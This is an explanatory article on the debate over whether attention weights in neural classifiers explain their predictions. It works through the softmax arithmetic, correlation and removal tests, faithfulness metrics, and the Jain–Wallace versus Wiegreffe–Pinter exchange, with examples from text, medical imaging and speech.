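# Do attention weights show which inputs drive a neural classifier's prediction? The debate and the planted-signal tests

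## What are attention weights, and why are they read as explanations?

Attention is a neural network component that combines information from many parts of an input by taking a weighted average. The parts may be the words of a film review, the moments of a recording or the tiles of a large medical image. An attention weight is the number that multiplies the network's internal vector for one part in that average. The network computes new weights for each input. The weights are usually non-negative and sum to 1, so they look like shares of a whole. Researchers often colour each word or tile by its weight and present the resulting attention map as the reason for the network's prediction. Whether that interpretation is justified depends on what the network computes.

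### From inputs to a weighted average

A neural classifier that gives one label to a whole sequence, such as "positive" or "negative" to a review, first turns the input at each position i into a vector h_i, the hidden state of that position. In some networks, h_i depends only on the input at position i. A recurrent network processes the sequence step by step, so each hidden state also depends on the one before it, and a bidirectional recurrent network makes a pass in each direction. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced the attention mechanism in a bidirectional translation system, where each hidden state contains information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words around position i.

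A scoring function, itself a small trained network, then maps each hidden state to a single number s_i. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

a_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_n))

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the weights sum to 1. Last, the network forms the weighted sum

c = a_1 h_1 + a_2 h_2 + … + a_n h_n

and an output layer computes the label from c. The translation system needs a fresh set of weights for each word it produces; the version with one set per sequence is the simplification that Raffel and Ellis (2015), in *Feed-Forward Networks with Attention Can Solve Some Long-Term Memory Problems*, proposed. In the standard recipe nobody tells the network where the weights should go. Training adjusts the scoring function along with everything else, and its only aim is to get the labels right.

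Here is the whole computation for the review "charming but dull", with invented numbers. The first coordinate of each hidden state stands for evidence that the review is positive, and the second for evidence that it is negative.

| Word | Hidden state h_i | Score s_i | exp(s_i) | Weight a_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charming | (3, 0) | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| but | (1, 1) | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |
| dull | (0, 3) | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |

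The exponentials add up to 11.107, and each weight is its exponential divided by that total. The weighted sum c is about (0.82, 2.09). If the output layer subtracts the first coordinate from the second and applies the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, the probability of "negative" is 0.78. The prediction in this example depends on the weights, because if all three words had a weight of one third, c would be (1.33, 1.33) and the probability would be exactly 0.5.

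Two properties of the softmax affect how a map looks. First, the weights depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to all three scores above would leave every weight unchanged, while adding 1 to one word's score would multiply that word's weight relative to the others by about 2.7. Second, the weights must sum to 1 even when nothing in the input is relevant. A recording of pure noise therefore also produces a map, quite possibly one with a bright spot.

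Unequal weights can improve a network's accuracy. Raffel and Ellis trained networks to add or multiply two marked numbers in sequences of 50 to 10,000 steps. Networks with attention reached 99.9% accuracy on addition and 99.4% on multiplication, compared with 77.4% and 55.5% for networks that used a plain average. Raffel and Ellis concluded that attention lets a model refer to specific points in a sequence. They also noted that any average over positions discards their order unless the hidden states already encode it.

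When the positions are moments in time, the same averaging is called temporal attention. *D-GATNet* (Ul Ain, Temizel and Jawed, 2026) uses it to classify brain scans of people with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The network cuts each scan into overlapping windows of 40 time points, computes a vector for each window, and takes a softmax-weighted sum of the vectors. The temporal weights in *Deep Dynamic Effective Connectivity Estimation from Multivariate Time Series* (Mahmood, Fu and colleagues, 2022), however, come from a formula without a softmax, so they need not sum to 1, and one cannot read them as shares.

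A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, computes many sets of attention weights for each input. In each layer, an attention head gives every position a new vector built from a weighted average over all positions, so an input of n positions produces an n-by-n table of weights per head. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, and the next layer starts from vectors that already combine information from several positions. A transformer with twelve layers of twelve heads computes 144 tables for one input, each with 10,000 weights if the input has 100 positions. Anyone who wants a single map must pick one head or merge the tables, and different choices can give different maps.

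### Why the weights look like reasons

In the simple classifier, attention weights are easy to read as explanations because the output layer receives the sequence only through c, and each hidden state enters c in proportion to its weight. A position with weight zero adds nothing to c. The network also computes the weights while making its prediction, whereas most other explanations require a separate procedure on the finished model. Training favours weights that reduce the error, so it is natural to expect larger weights on the informative parts of the input.

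Attention weights apply to hidden states, but a review coloured by attention weight highlights words. Reading the colours as an explanation assumes that the weight at position t measures how important the word at position t was for the decision. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) state this assumption explicitly in *Staying True to Your Word*. They also point out that in a bidirectional network the weight pertains to the word in its context, because the hidden state has drawn on the entire sequence.

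Researchers began reading attention weights as explanations in machine translation. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted their weights as a grid with English words along one side and French words along the other. For "European Economic Area", which French renders in the reverse order, the weights moved ahead to "Area" for the word "zone" and then back through "Economic" and "European". They wrote that such plots show which source positions the model treated as more important for each word it generated. A reader can at least check this in translation, since most words have a counterpart in the other language. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared attention with the output of a standard word-alignment program and reported that attention may settle on alignments that match neither the program's output nor intuition. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay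 Attention to?* (2017) traced part of the mismatch to context words that influence a translation without being its counterpart.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) wrote in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models", at least for tasks in which inputs align with outputs, such as translation or summarization. Jain and Wallace (2019) quoted this sentence in *Attention is not Explanation* as the common view of the field, but left out the qualification about tasks. That qualification matters for classifiers, because a label such as "negative" has no counterpart among the words of a review.

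Work on classification still treated attention weights as explanations. *Interpretable Structure-aware Document Encoders with Hierarchical Attention* (2019) displays the weights for a Wikipedia article that the model correctly classified as being about an artist. The section on the subject's career received more weight, and the paper concludes that the display shows which parts of a document influence the prediction. Its only evidence is this one article, in which the model gave more weight to a sensible-looking section. Jain and Wallace give the example of a scathing film review in which the word "waste" has a high weight, which tempts readers to conclude that "waste" made the model answer "negative". Their challenge to that inference started a debate, which Bibal, Cardon and colleagues survey in *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022).

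A reader can judge whether the highlighted word in a film review makes sense, but can't do the same for a brain scan of a person at rest, because nobody knows in advance which moments distinguish a patient from a healthy person. Mahmood and colleagues apply temporal attention to such scans and present the highlighted moments as candidate markers of disease. They also tried it on speech recordings that contain a target word, where the right moment is known.

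In the ADHD study, Ul Ain and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 85% on 194 people. Their model's graph attention, which weights connections between brain regions, points mainly to the cerebellum and parietal areas. Because earlier research had linked several of these regions to ADHD, they call the results "attention derived biomarkers". Kim, Ye and Kim (2021), in *Learning Dynamic Graph Representation of Brain Connectome with Spatio-Temporal Attention*, similarly argue that agreement with known neuroscience further validates their method. Such agreement is some evidence, but its strength depends on how easily randomly chosen regions would have agreed as well, and the ADHD study doesn't make that comparison. The accuracy figure shows that the scans contain usable information, but not which regions contain it.

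Pathology has gone furthest in showing attention maps to users. A digitized tissue slide is too large to process whole, so software cuts it into patches, and usually only the whole slide has a diagnosis. Classifying a bag of items when only the bag has a label is called multiple-instance learning. In *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) used attention to pool the patches, hoping that high weights would fall on the patches responsible for the diagnosis and so give a doctor regions to inspect. They called the weights only a proxy for scores of individual patches. *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images* (2020) made a stronger claim, presenting the heatmap as a means to interpret the tissue structure "used for diagnosis".

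Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026) report in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* that the practice continues, but they consider its reliability an open question. They note that models are trained only to predict the slide's label, and that a staining artefact or a quirk of the dataset can also receive high weights. Their own network squeezes every score into the range from 0 to 1 before the softmax, so no patch can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of any other, even if the colour scale makes the difference look larger.

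### Three claims behind one heatmap

Someone who shows an attention map may be making any of three claims, and the map looks the same in each case. The *evidence claim* is that the highlighted part of the input justifies the label. The *use claim* is that the model used that part to reach its prediction. The *change claim* is that altering or removing that part would change the prediction.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose pathologists at one hospital mark their cancer slides with a pen, and the network has learned to detect the ink. A map that highlights the ink may correctly show what the network used and what would change its prediction, but the ink is not evidence of disease in the tissue. Or suppose a slide has two tumour patches, either of which would be enough for the prediction. The network may use both, but deleting only one leaves the prediction unchanged,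 so the use claim is true of each patch and the change claim is false.

Each claim needs a different check. *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026) compares the heatmap of a lung cancer slide with a pathologist's outline of the tumour, which tests the evidence claim. Hashimoto and colleagues' procedure also partly tests this claim, by checking whether a highly weighted patch differs significantly from similar normal tissue. A patch could pass that test and still have had little effect on the prediction.

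Testing the change claim requires an intervention. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) sets chosen attention weights to zero, rescales the rest to sum to 1 and runs the output layer again. Doing this to "dull" in the example above leaves weights of 0.731 for "charming" and 0.269 for "but", and the probability of "negative" falls from 0.78 to 0.10. This removes a hidden state, not the word itself. Deleting part of the input has a different problem. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that a blanked-out patch looks like no real tissue, which distorts the result. The prediction may change simply because the input is now unusual.

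Most people who call a map an explanation have the use claim in mind. No single measurement settles that claim, so researchers have to infer it from interventions and knowledge of the architecture. The same problem applies to every attribution method, meaning any procedure that scores each input's importance to a prediction.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually used, and plausible if it looks right to people, whether or not the model worked that way. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, show why the difference matters with the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a false account of the model's reasoning, which is possibly the worst outcome. They therefore argue that human judgements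 of what a model ought to use cannot measure faithfulness. They also argue that any claim that a design is "inherently interpretable" must be verified, and this includes attention, even though it is part of the model.

The literature does not use "faithful" consistently. Tutek and Šnajder first describe a faithful measure as one that represents the true reasoning behind a decision, but when they make the idea precise, they let a human reader decide which words are relevant. A map that agrees with the reader then counts as faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg would call that map plausible, and their usage is better because it allows for a model that reaches the right label by relying on the wrong words.

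Natural data often lacks a complete record of where the evidence for a label lies, so some experimenters create one. They insert a pattern, called the planted signal, at a recorded location and tie it to the label. They then score the attention map against that location, which serves as the ground truth. A map that highlights the location supports the claim that attention shows where the evidence is. Whether it also supports the claim that the network used that evidence depends on whether the network could have reached the label some other way.

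## Do attention weights agree with other measures of importance?

Researchers can test attention without a planted signal by comparing its weights with other measures of importance. If attention and a second measure rank the words of a review in the same order, that is some evidence for both. If they disagree, one of them may be wrong about the model, or the two may measure different things.

### Correlation with gradients and leave-one-out scores

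Besides replacing the trained attention weights with others, Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. The *gradient* is how fast the output changes when the network's input for that word changes slightly, and they computed it with the attention weights held fixed. The *leave-one-out score* is how much the output probabilities change when the word is deleted and the whole network is run again. Their tasks were classification, question answering and natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The texts included tweets of about 20 words and hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000.

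A network's encoder turns inputs into hidden states. Most of the results come from networks with a bidirectional recurrent encoder. Other networks, trained for comparison, had a word-by-word encoder, in which each hidden state depends on only one word.

They used Kendall's tau to compare two rankings. Tau is the share of word pairs in a text that both measures put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.4 means that the measures agree on 70% of the pairs, compared with about 50% for random rankings.

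The table shows the average tau between attention weights and each measure for some of the datasets. A range covers the different classes.

| Dataset | Recurrent encoder, gradient | Recurrent encoder, leave-one-out | Word-by-word encoder, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Newsgroup posts, hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
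| Discharge summaries, diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Discharge summaries, type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions that need two facts from a story | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Natural language inference | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

With the recurrent encoder, the correlations are positive but mostly weak, and for the newsgroup posts they are close to zero. Almost every discharge summary shows a statistically significant correlation, but a 2,000-word text is long enough for even a weak correlation to be significant. The correlations are higher with the word-by-word encoder on every dataset.

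Part of that rise comes from how the gradient is calculated. When each hidden state depends on one word and the attention weights are held fixed, word t can affect the output only through the term a_t h_t, so its gradient includes a_t as a factor. Some correlation between the gradient and the attention weight is therefore almost unavoidable, which makes the 0.69 for film reviews weaker evidence for attention than it looks.

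Irrelevant words may also explain the low values of tau. Most words in a long text hardly matter, and if their order is arbitrary, they lower tau even when two measures agree on the few words that do matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this problem, but reply that gradients and leave-one-out scores had to rank the same irrelevant words and still correlated with each other more strongly than either did with attention, by 0.2 or more on average. Natural language inference was the only exception. Their reply is reasonable, but gradients and leave-one-out scores both measure how the output responds to a change in the word, so they may rank even trivial words alike. Jain and Wallace leave open the possibility that attention agrees with these measures on the top few words.

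Gradients and leave-one-out scores don't agree all that well with each other either. Their correlation is 0.2 to 0.25 higher than attention's average, which puts it at roughly 0.5 to 0.6, so they still order a fifth to a quarter of all word pairs differently. Jain and Wallace say that neither measure is ground truth, and that how strong a correlation "should" be is subjective. Their results show that someone who replaced an attention map with a gradient map would often explain the same prediction differently, but they can't show which explanation is right.

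### How many weights must go before the prediction changes?

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith tested attention weights by setting some to zero and rescaling the rest, as in the earlier "charming but dull" example. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero, giving the output layer inputs unlike those it was trained on. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews. The final attention layer weighted words in some models and whole sentences in others.

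The first test removed a single weight, either the largest or one chosen at random. Removing the largest nearly always changed the output more, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were nearly equal. But the change was often tiny, even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4. In the vast majority of documents, removing the highest-weighted sentence left the predicted class unchanged, although these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to weight.

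Serrano and Smith next removed hidden states one at a time, from the largest attention weight down, until the predicted class changed. If attention ranks importance well, few removals should be needed. The ideal comparison would be the smallest set of removals that changes the class, but finding it would mean trying every subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each added word. They therefore compared attention with three other orderings: a random one, one by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight, and one by that gradient multiplied by the weight.

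Attention often needed fewer removals than the random ordering, but it did worse than the gradient ordering. In ten of the 16 models whose encoders mixed information between positions, the gradient ordering needed fewer removals than attention on more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the gradient ordering beat attention at least 1.6 times as often as it lost.

The encoder mattered here as well. Models with recurrent encoders over words often kept their prediction until a large share of the hidden states had been removed. Models whose encoder used only a word's near neighbours changed their prediction much sooner, and models with no encoder changed it even sooner. Without an encoder, attention did as well as the gradients or better, though the product of the two was often best. Similarly, Jain and Wallace found that attention correlated most strongly with other measures when hidden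 states contained no context.

Gradient-based rankings have an advantage in this test. A weight multiplied by its gradient is a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if that weight fell to zero, which is nearly what the test measures. Their better results show that removing weights in order of attention is not the fastest way to change a prediction. Attention may still contain information about importance, and Serrano and Smith conclude only that it is a noisy predictor.

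### Zeroing a weight is not the same as deleting an input

In one special case, zeroing a weight and deleting an input come to the same thing. Suppose again that each hidden state depends on one input alone. Deleting input t leaves the scores of all the others as they were, so the softmax divides their old weights by 1 − a_t. The new weighted sum c′ differs from the old one by

c′ − c = (a_t / (1 − a_t)) × (c − h_t)

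Zeroing a_t and rescaling the rest gives exactly the same change. By the formula, the effect of a removal depends on both the weight and the distance between h_t and the current average. Removing a position changes nothing if its hidden state equals the average, even if its weight is large, and almost nothing if its weight is near zero, however far its hidden state is from the average.

In a recurrent network the two interventions come apart. After the weight of "dull" has gone to zero, the hidden states of "charming" and "but" may still contain information about "dull". Deleting the word changes every hidden state, and therefore every attention weight. The two tests differ in what the network gets to compute again:

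| Intervention | What goes | What the network recomputes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero a weight and rescale | One hidden state's share of the sum | The output layer |
| Delete an input | The input and all its traces elsewhere | Hidden states, attention weights and output layer |

Zeroing tests whether attention correctly ranks the inputs to the attention layer. Serrano and Smith describe this as the lowest standard one might expect attention to meet. A heatmap over words is meant to show which words matter, so it also has to pass a harder test, in which words are deleted from the text.

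Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) ran that harder test in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, using five datasets and five encoders, including the transformer BERT. Before applying their own method, they deleted the word at the top of each ranking and counted how often the predicted class changed. They did this for additive attention, which computes its scores with a small network, and for dot-product attention, which multiplies each hidden state by a learned vector.

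| Ranking | Additive attention | Dot-product attention |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Gradient with respect to the weight | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| Weight multiplied by gradient | 11.7% | 8.2% |

On this test, attention weights and gradients perform about equally for additive attention. Gradients did clearly better in Serrano and Smith's experiments, but that advantage does not hold for every kind of removal, although the two papers also differ in their models and in how many items they remove. Deleting the word chosen by either ranking left about nine in ten predictions unchanged.

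For large language models, Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, separate two further cases. After a word's input vector is blanked, the model can either compute new attention weights or be forced to keep the weights from the original text. If it computes new weights, it may give more weight to other words that provide the same information. Keeping the old weights isolates the effect of losing the word's own content.

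### Redundant evidence defeats both gradients and deletion

Removing a word that the network used may not change its prediction, as with the slide that has two tumour patches. Serrano and Smith suggest that many documents repeat the evidence, as when a question mentions sport in a few sentences and any one of them would be enough to classify it.

The smallest example is a logical OR. Let x_1 and x_2 each be 1 if a piece of evidence is present and 0 if it is absent, and let the model compute

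y = 1 − (1 − x_1)(1 − x_2)

Suppose a classifier's output is y = x_1 + x_2 − x_1x_2, where each input is 1 if a piece of evidence is present and 0 if it is absent. The output is then 1 if at least one piece is present. When both are present, deleting either one leaves y at 1, so both leave-one-out scores are 0. The gradient for x_1 is 1 − x_2, which is also 0, and so is the gradient for x_2. Yet deleting both inputs changes y from 1 to 0, so the prediction depended entirely on them.

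In this example, gradients and leave-one-out scores agree perfectly, and both imply that neither input mattered. An attention map that gave each input a weight of one half would disagree with them but describe the model better. This weakens any argument from correlation, because two measures that agree with each other may share the same error.

Scoring sets of inputs helps. The usual metrics are *comprehensiveness*, which asks whether removing the highlighted words lowers the model's confidence, and *sufficiency*, which asks whether the highlighted words alone preserve the prediction. If p(x) is the probability of the predicted label for the full text, R is the highlighted set and x without R is the rest, one can write them as

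comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

loss of sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency loss. In the OR example, with y as the probability, highlighting only x_1 gives 0 for both, because x_1 is enough for the prediction but not necessary. Highlighting both inputs raises comprehensiveness to 1 and leaves sufficiency loss at 0, the best possible scores. The metrics can therefore detect redundant evidence, provided the highlighted set contains all of it.

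### Removal scores depend on strange inputs and on how much remains

Deleting words creates unfamiliar inputs, as blanking out patches of a slide does. Huang and Chan point out that the model's response to these inputs may reveal little about how it processed the full sentence. This problem especially affects sufficiency tests, which may leave only a few disconnected words. Deleting words in random order is a partial control because it also produces odd texts. But removing a verb may damage a sentence more than removing a random word, regardless of how much evidence the verb provides.

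Soft removal is meant to keep the text closer to the original. The soft sufficiency test keeps each word's input vector with a probability equal to the word's importance score and otherwise replaces it with zeros. The soft comprehensiveness test instead uses the score as the probability of removal. Both tests then measure how far the model's output distribution moves, relative to how far it moves when every word is blank.

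Huang and Chan show that the results of this procedure depend on how many words a map retains, not only on the map's quality. The expected share of words kept equals the average score, so a method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the text. For example, a map that gives every word a score of 1 doesn't distinguish between words, yet it keeps the whole text in the sufficiency test and gets the maximum score. In the comprehensiveness test it removes the whole text and gets the same score as total blanking. Raw softmax weights have the opposite problem. They sum to 1, so they would keep one word on average, however long the text is.

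They fix this by raising all the scores in a map to a power, chosen so that the average score equals a target that is the same for every method. A map that gives every word the same score then amounts to deleting words at random, and it no longer benefits from having high scores overall. They plot results for a range of targets because one method may find a few words that suffice while another covers more of the evidence. In their tests on the language models Llama and Mistral, no method was consistently best on the corrected sufficiency score. Their own method, which combines gradients with attention, did well on comprehensiveness.

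### Two masking tests that favour attention

Recent work on signals that change over time has used removal tests to defend attention. In *SpikCTU*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a small network that recognises spoken commands. The network goes over each recording up to eight times, computing new attention weights over moments in time each time. After training it on a dataset of 35 words, they masked parts of the input and measured accuracy on 20,382 test recordings.

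| Input masked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.74% |
| The 10% of time bins with the least attention | 81.16% |
| A random 10% | 77.19% |
| The 10% with the most attention at the last step | 64.09% |

This is good evidence that the attended moments matter. The experimenters masked the input itself, which is the harder test, and they masked the same share of the recording each time, so the number of retained bins can't explain the difference. The network had also been trained on recordings with up to 10% of the time steps masked, so the masked test recordings were less unfamiliar to it than texts with missing words usually are to a text classifier.

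However, the experiment compared attention only with random bins, not with another method of ranking them. A recording of one word may contain stretches of near-silence, so masking the loudest moments might do as much damage as masking the most attended ones. Li and colleagues are cautious about the changes in attention from step to step. Masking the bins that were most attended at the first step did about as much harm as masking those from the last, and attention moved more when the network's answer changed, whether from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

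Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, tested a model that forecasts irregular measurements, such as the blood values of patients in intensive care. The model assigns attention weights to variables, each represented by its latest value and recent trend, rather than to moments in time. Following the method in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, they set the three largest weights to zero and rescaled the others. The mean squared error rose by 0.0417 from about 0.002. Zeroing the three smallest weights left the error almost unchanged, and they conclude that the weights are "indeed faithful".

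That conclusion is too strong. A weight near zero contributes almost nothing to the weighted sum, so by the formula for c′ − c, removing it has almost no effect at the attention layer. The contrast between removing the largest and smallest weights would therefore appear in nearly any attention model, even one that ranked its large weights poorly. Joshi and Hauskrecht report neither a random ordering nor a gradient ordering, the comparisons that made the original test informative.

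The size of the increase in error also needs careful interpretation. For oxygen saturation, the error grew to about 130 times its normal level, while for a liver enzyme it grew by less than half. Some of the larger increases may come from sums of hidden states unlike any that the later layers received in training. The test does show that the model depends on the variables with large weights as a group, but a doctor can't use it to tell whether the first-ranked variable mattered more than the third.

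### Maps that help another model

Another way to test an explanation is to check whether it helps someone else reproduce the model's behaviour. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) used a second neural network in place of a human. They used eight methods to compute attribution maps for a trained translation model, the teacher, and gave the maps to a student network that learned to translate from scratch. They judged one method better than another if its maps helped the student more.

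With the teacher model Marian, the three most helpful kinds of map were attention maps, a gradient method applied to a hidden layer, and value zeroing, which blanks one word's content inside the attention layer and measures how far the other representations move. The best maps raised the student's BLEU score, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, by up to 20 points for German to English and 28.8 for French to English. With mBART, a larger multilingual teacher, value zeroing helped most in every comparison. For German to English, mBART's attention maps made the student worse under three of the four ways of supplying them.

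Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the maps using the target translation and gave them to the student during testing as well as training. A map could therefore reveal something about the answer, so these gains don't measure ordinary translation ability. The researchers call this setting idealised and use the scores only to compare methods.

Even that comparison is biased towards attention. The experimenters added each map to the scores in the student's attention layers, multiplied or averaged it with them, or replaced the scores with the map. Attention maps already have a form that suits this use. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also trained a separate transformer to reproduce the maps and found that the maps it reproduced most accurately helped the student most. Attention maps were the easiest to reproduce. An attention map may therefore help the student because a transformer can use it easily,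 whether or not it shows which words determined the teacher's translation.

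## If other weights give the same prediction, do the original ones still explain it?

The tests so far compared attention with gradients or with the effect of removing something. Jain and Wallace also asked whether the same models' predictions would have changed if the attention weights had been different. If not, they argue, a map of the original weights can hardly explain the prediction.

Different attention weights can give the same prediction for the review "charming but dull". The probability of "negative" depends only on the weight of "dull" minus the weight of "charming", because the hidden state of "but" counts equally for both labels. With the original weights, that difference is 0.665 − 0.245 = 0.42. Weights of 0 for "charming", 0.58 for "but" and 0.42 for "dull" give the same difference, so the probability stays at 0.78. Judged by the new weights, however, "but" is the most important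 word.

Longer texts allow far more changes to the weights that keep the prediction the same. A classifier with two labels reduces the weighted sum to a single number, so keeping its output fixed puts one constraint on the weights, and the rule that they sum to 1 adds another. A film review of 179 words, the average length in one of the datasets, therefore leaves 177 independent ways to shift the weights, as long as none of them becomes negative.

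### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace measured changes in the prediction with the *total variation distance* (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. With two classes, it is simply how far the probability of either class moves. To compare two sets of attention weights, a and b, they used the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD). If m is the average of the two sets, then

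JSD(a, b) = ½ Σ a_i ln(a_i / m_i) + ½ Σ b_i ln(b_i / m_i)

The JSD is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical. It reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when no position has weight in both sets. For the two maps of "charming but dull", it is 0.20.

In their simpler experiment, they kept each text's hidden states, randomly shuffled the trained weights across positions 100 times, and took the median TVD. Many predictions barely changed, even when a single word had held much of the weight. For example, the model gave the scathing film review with the highlighted word "waste" a 0.01 probability of being "positive", and shuffling changed that by a median of 0.006.

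That number may understate how much the model's output depends on its attention weights. A probability near 0 or 1 lies on the flat part of the logistic function, where a large change in the logit produces only a small change in the probability. Going from 0.010 to 0.018 is a TVD of only 0.008, but it almost doubles the odds of "positive". A small TVD is therefore weak evidence that the weights had no effect on a confident prediction.

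The other experiment searched for *adversarial* weights, which differ as much as possible from the trained ones but leave the prediction almost unchanged. The search ran separately for each text and held the rest of the network fixed. It allowed the output to change by a TVD of up to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, which has more possible outputs. For many texts, it found weights whose JSD from the trained ones was close to the maximum. In the review above, the adversarial weights highlight "was" instead of "waste", and the output is still 0.01. Such weights were only slightly harder to find when the original weights were strongly peaked.

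Discharge summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception. When the model had correctly detected the disease, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a great deal, and the search found no very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words identify diabetes almost with certainty, so the prediction changes sharply when those words lose their weight. For patients without diabetes, attention could be shifted to almost any other words with little effect on the prediction.

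A high Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between two sets of attention weights doesn't always mean they offer different explanations. Tutek and Šnajder point out that moving weight among the same relevant words can create endless alternatives. If a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", shifting all the weight from one to the other gives the maximum JSD, but few readers would call that a different explanation of the prediction.

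### Must an explanation be the only one?

One can write the argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. An attention map faithfully explains a prediction only if a very different map would have come with a different prediction.
2. For many predictions, very different weights leave the output almost unchanged.
3. Therefore, for many predictions, the attention map is not a faithful explanation.

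Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object to both premises. Against the second, they argue that attention weights are "not a primitive". The component that computes them is trained together with the rest of the network, and the parts depend on one another. Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and set the weights separately for each text. They showed that the output layer can give the same prediction with other weights, but not that any trained model would produce those weights. They acknowledge that the attention component may be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights.

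Wiegreffe and Pinter dispute the first premise, arguing that "existence does not entail exclusivity": attention may provide one of several possible explanations. If explaining means giving people a plausible account, several accounts can be good at once, and only a study with people can judge them. Wiegreffe and Pinter take the demand for uniqueness more seriously when the goal is faithfulness. They agree that a model's ability to produce several very different sets of weights for the same prediction would show that attention analysis doesn't capture how its inputs lead to its outputs.

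Even for faithfulness, the first premise is too strong. If someone adds 3 and 4 to get 7, the fact that 5 and 2 also make 7 doesn't change which numbers that person added. Likewise, a network that put all its weight on one of two tumour patches got its evidence from that patch, even if the other would have led to the same diagnosis. The use claim is about the computation that took place, so other computations with the same result don't refute it.

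The experiments do undermine a stronger reading of the attention map, in which highlighting "waste" means that the model answered "negative" because it attended to that word rather than to others. If attention to "was" would have led to the same answer, that reading is false. The argument therefore refutes a version of the change claim, in which the attention itself made the difference, but not the use claim.

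A joint talk by Jain and Wiegreffe (2023), *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, summarises Jain and Wallace's rejoinder. Jain and Wallace accept that the proper object of study is the attention component rather than a single heatmap, but ask why researchers then keep showing heatmaps for a handful of examples. They also accept that a prediction can have several valid causes, but ask whether attention identifies the one the model used. The second question is a good reply, because rejecting the demand for a unique explanation removes an argument against attention without providing one in its favour.

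### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

To get such evidence, Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on recurrent networks that choose between two labels, using the same datasets as the original experiments. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained networks whose attention weights were all equal. If such a network performs as well as one with learned weights, the learned weights weren't needed, and there is little reason to look for explanations in them. With equal weights, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 for the type of anaemia, and from 0.902 to 0.879 for full film reviews. It fell by less than 0.01 for single sentences from film reviews, newsgroup posts and news articles. They dropped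 the newsgroup posts and news articles because, they wrote, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept the film-review sentences as a borderline case, although F1 fell by 0.009 there, hardly more than the 0.008 for newsgroup posts.

This test weakens part of the original evidence, because shuffling the weights should do little harm on a dataset where equal weights do just as well. It is also an easy check to run before publishing an attention map.

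Next they trained eight networks from different seeds and compared their attention weights with the original network's, to see how much attention varies when nobody tries to change it. For film-review sentences the weights were surprisingly stable. For patients without diabetes they varied so much that the adversarial weights looked less remarkable. This variation also counts against using the diabetes attention weights as explanations, since ordinary retraining would have changed the weights a reader saw. Jain and Wiegreffe acknowledge this interpretation in their talk.

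For the third test, they trained and tested a simpler network that encodes each word separately, and made it use the weights that the recurrent network had computed for each text. The table shows the simpler network's F1 scores with different weights.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
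| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarially trained recurrent network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

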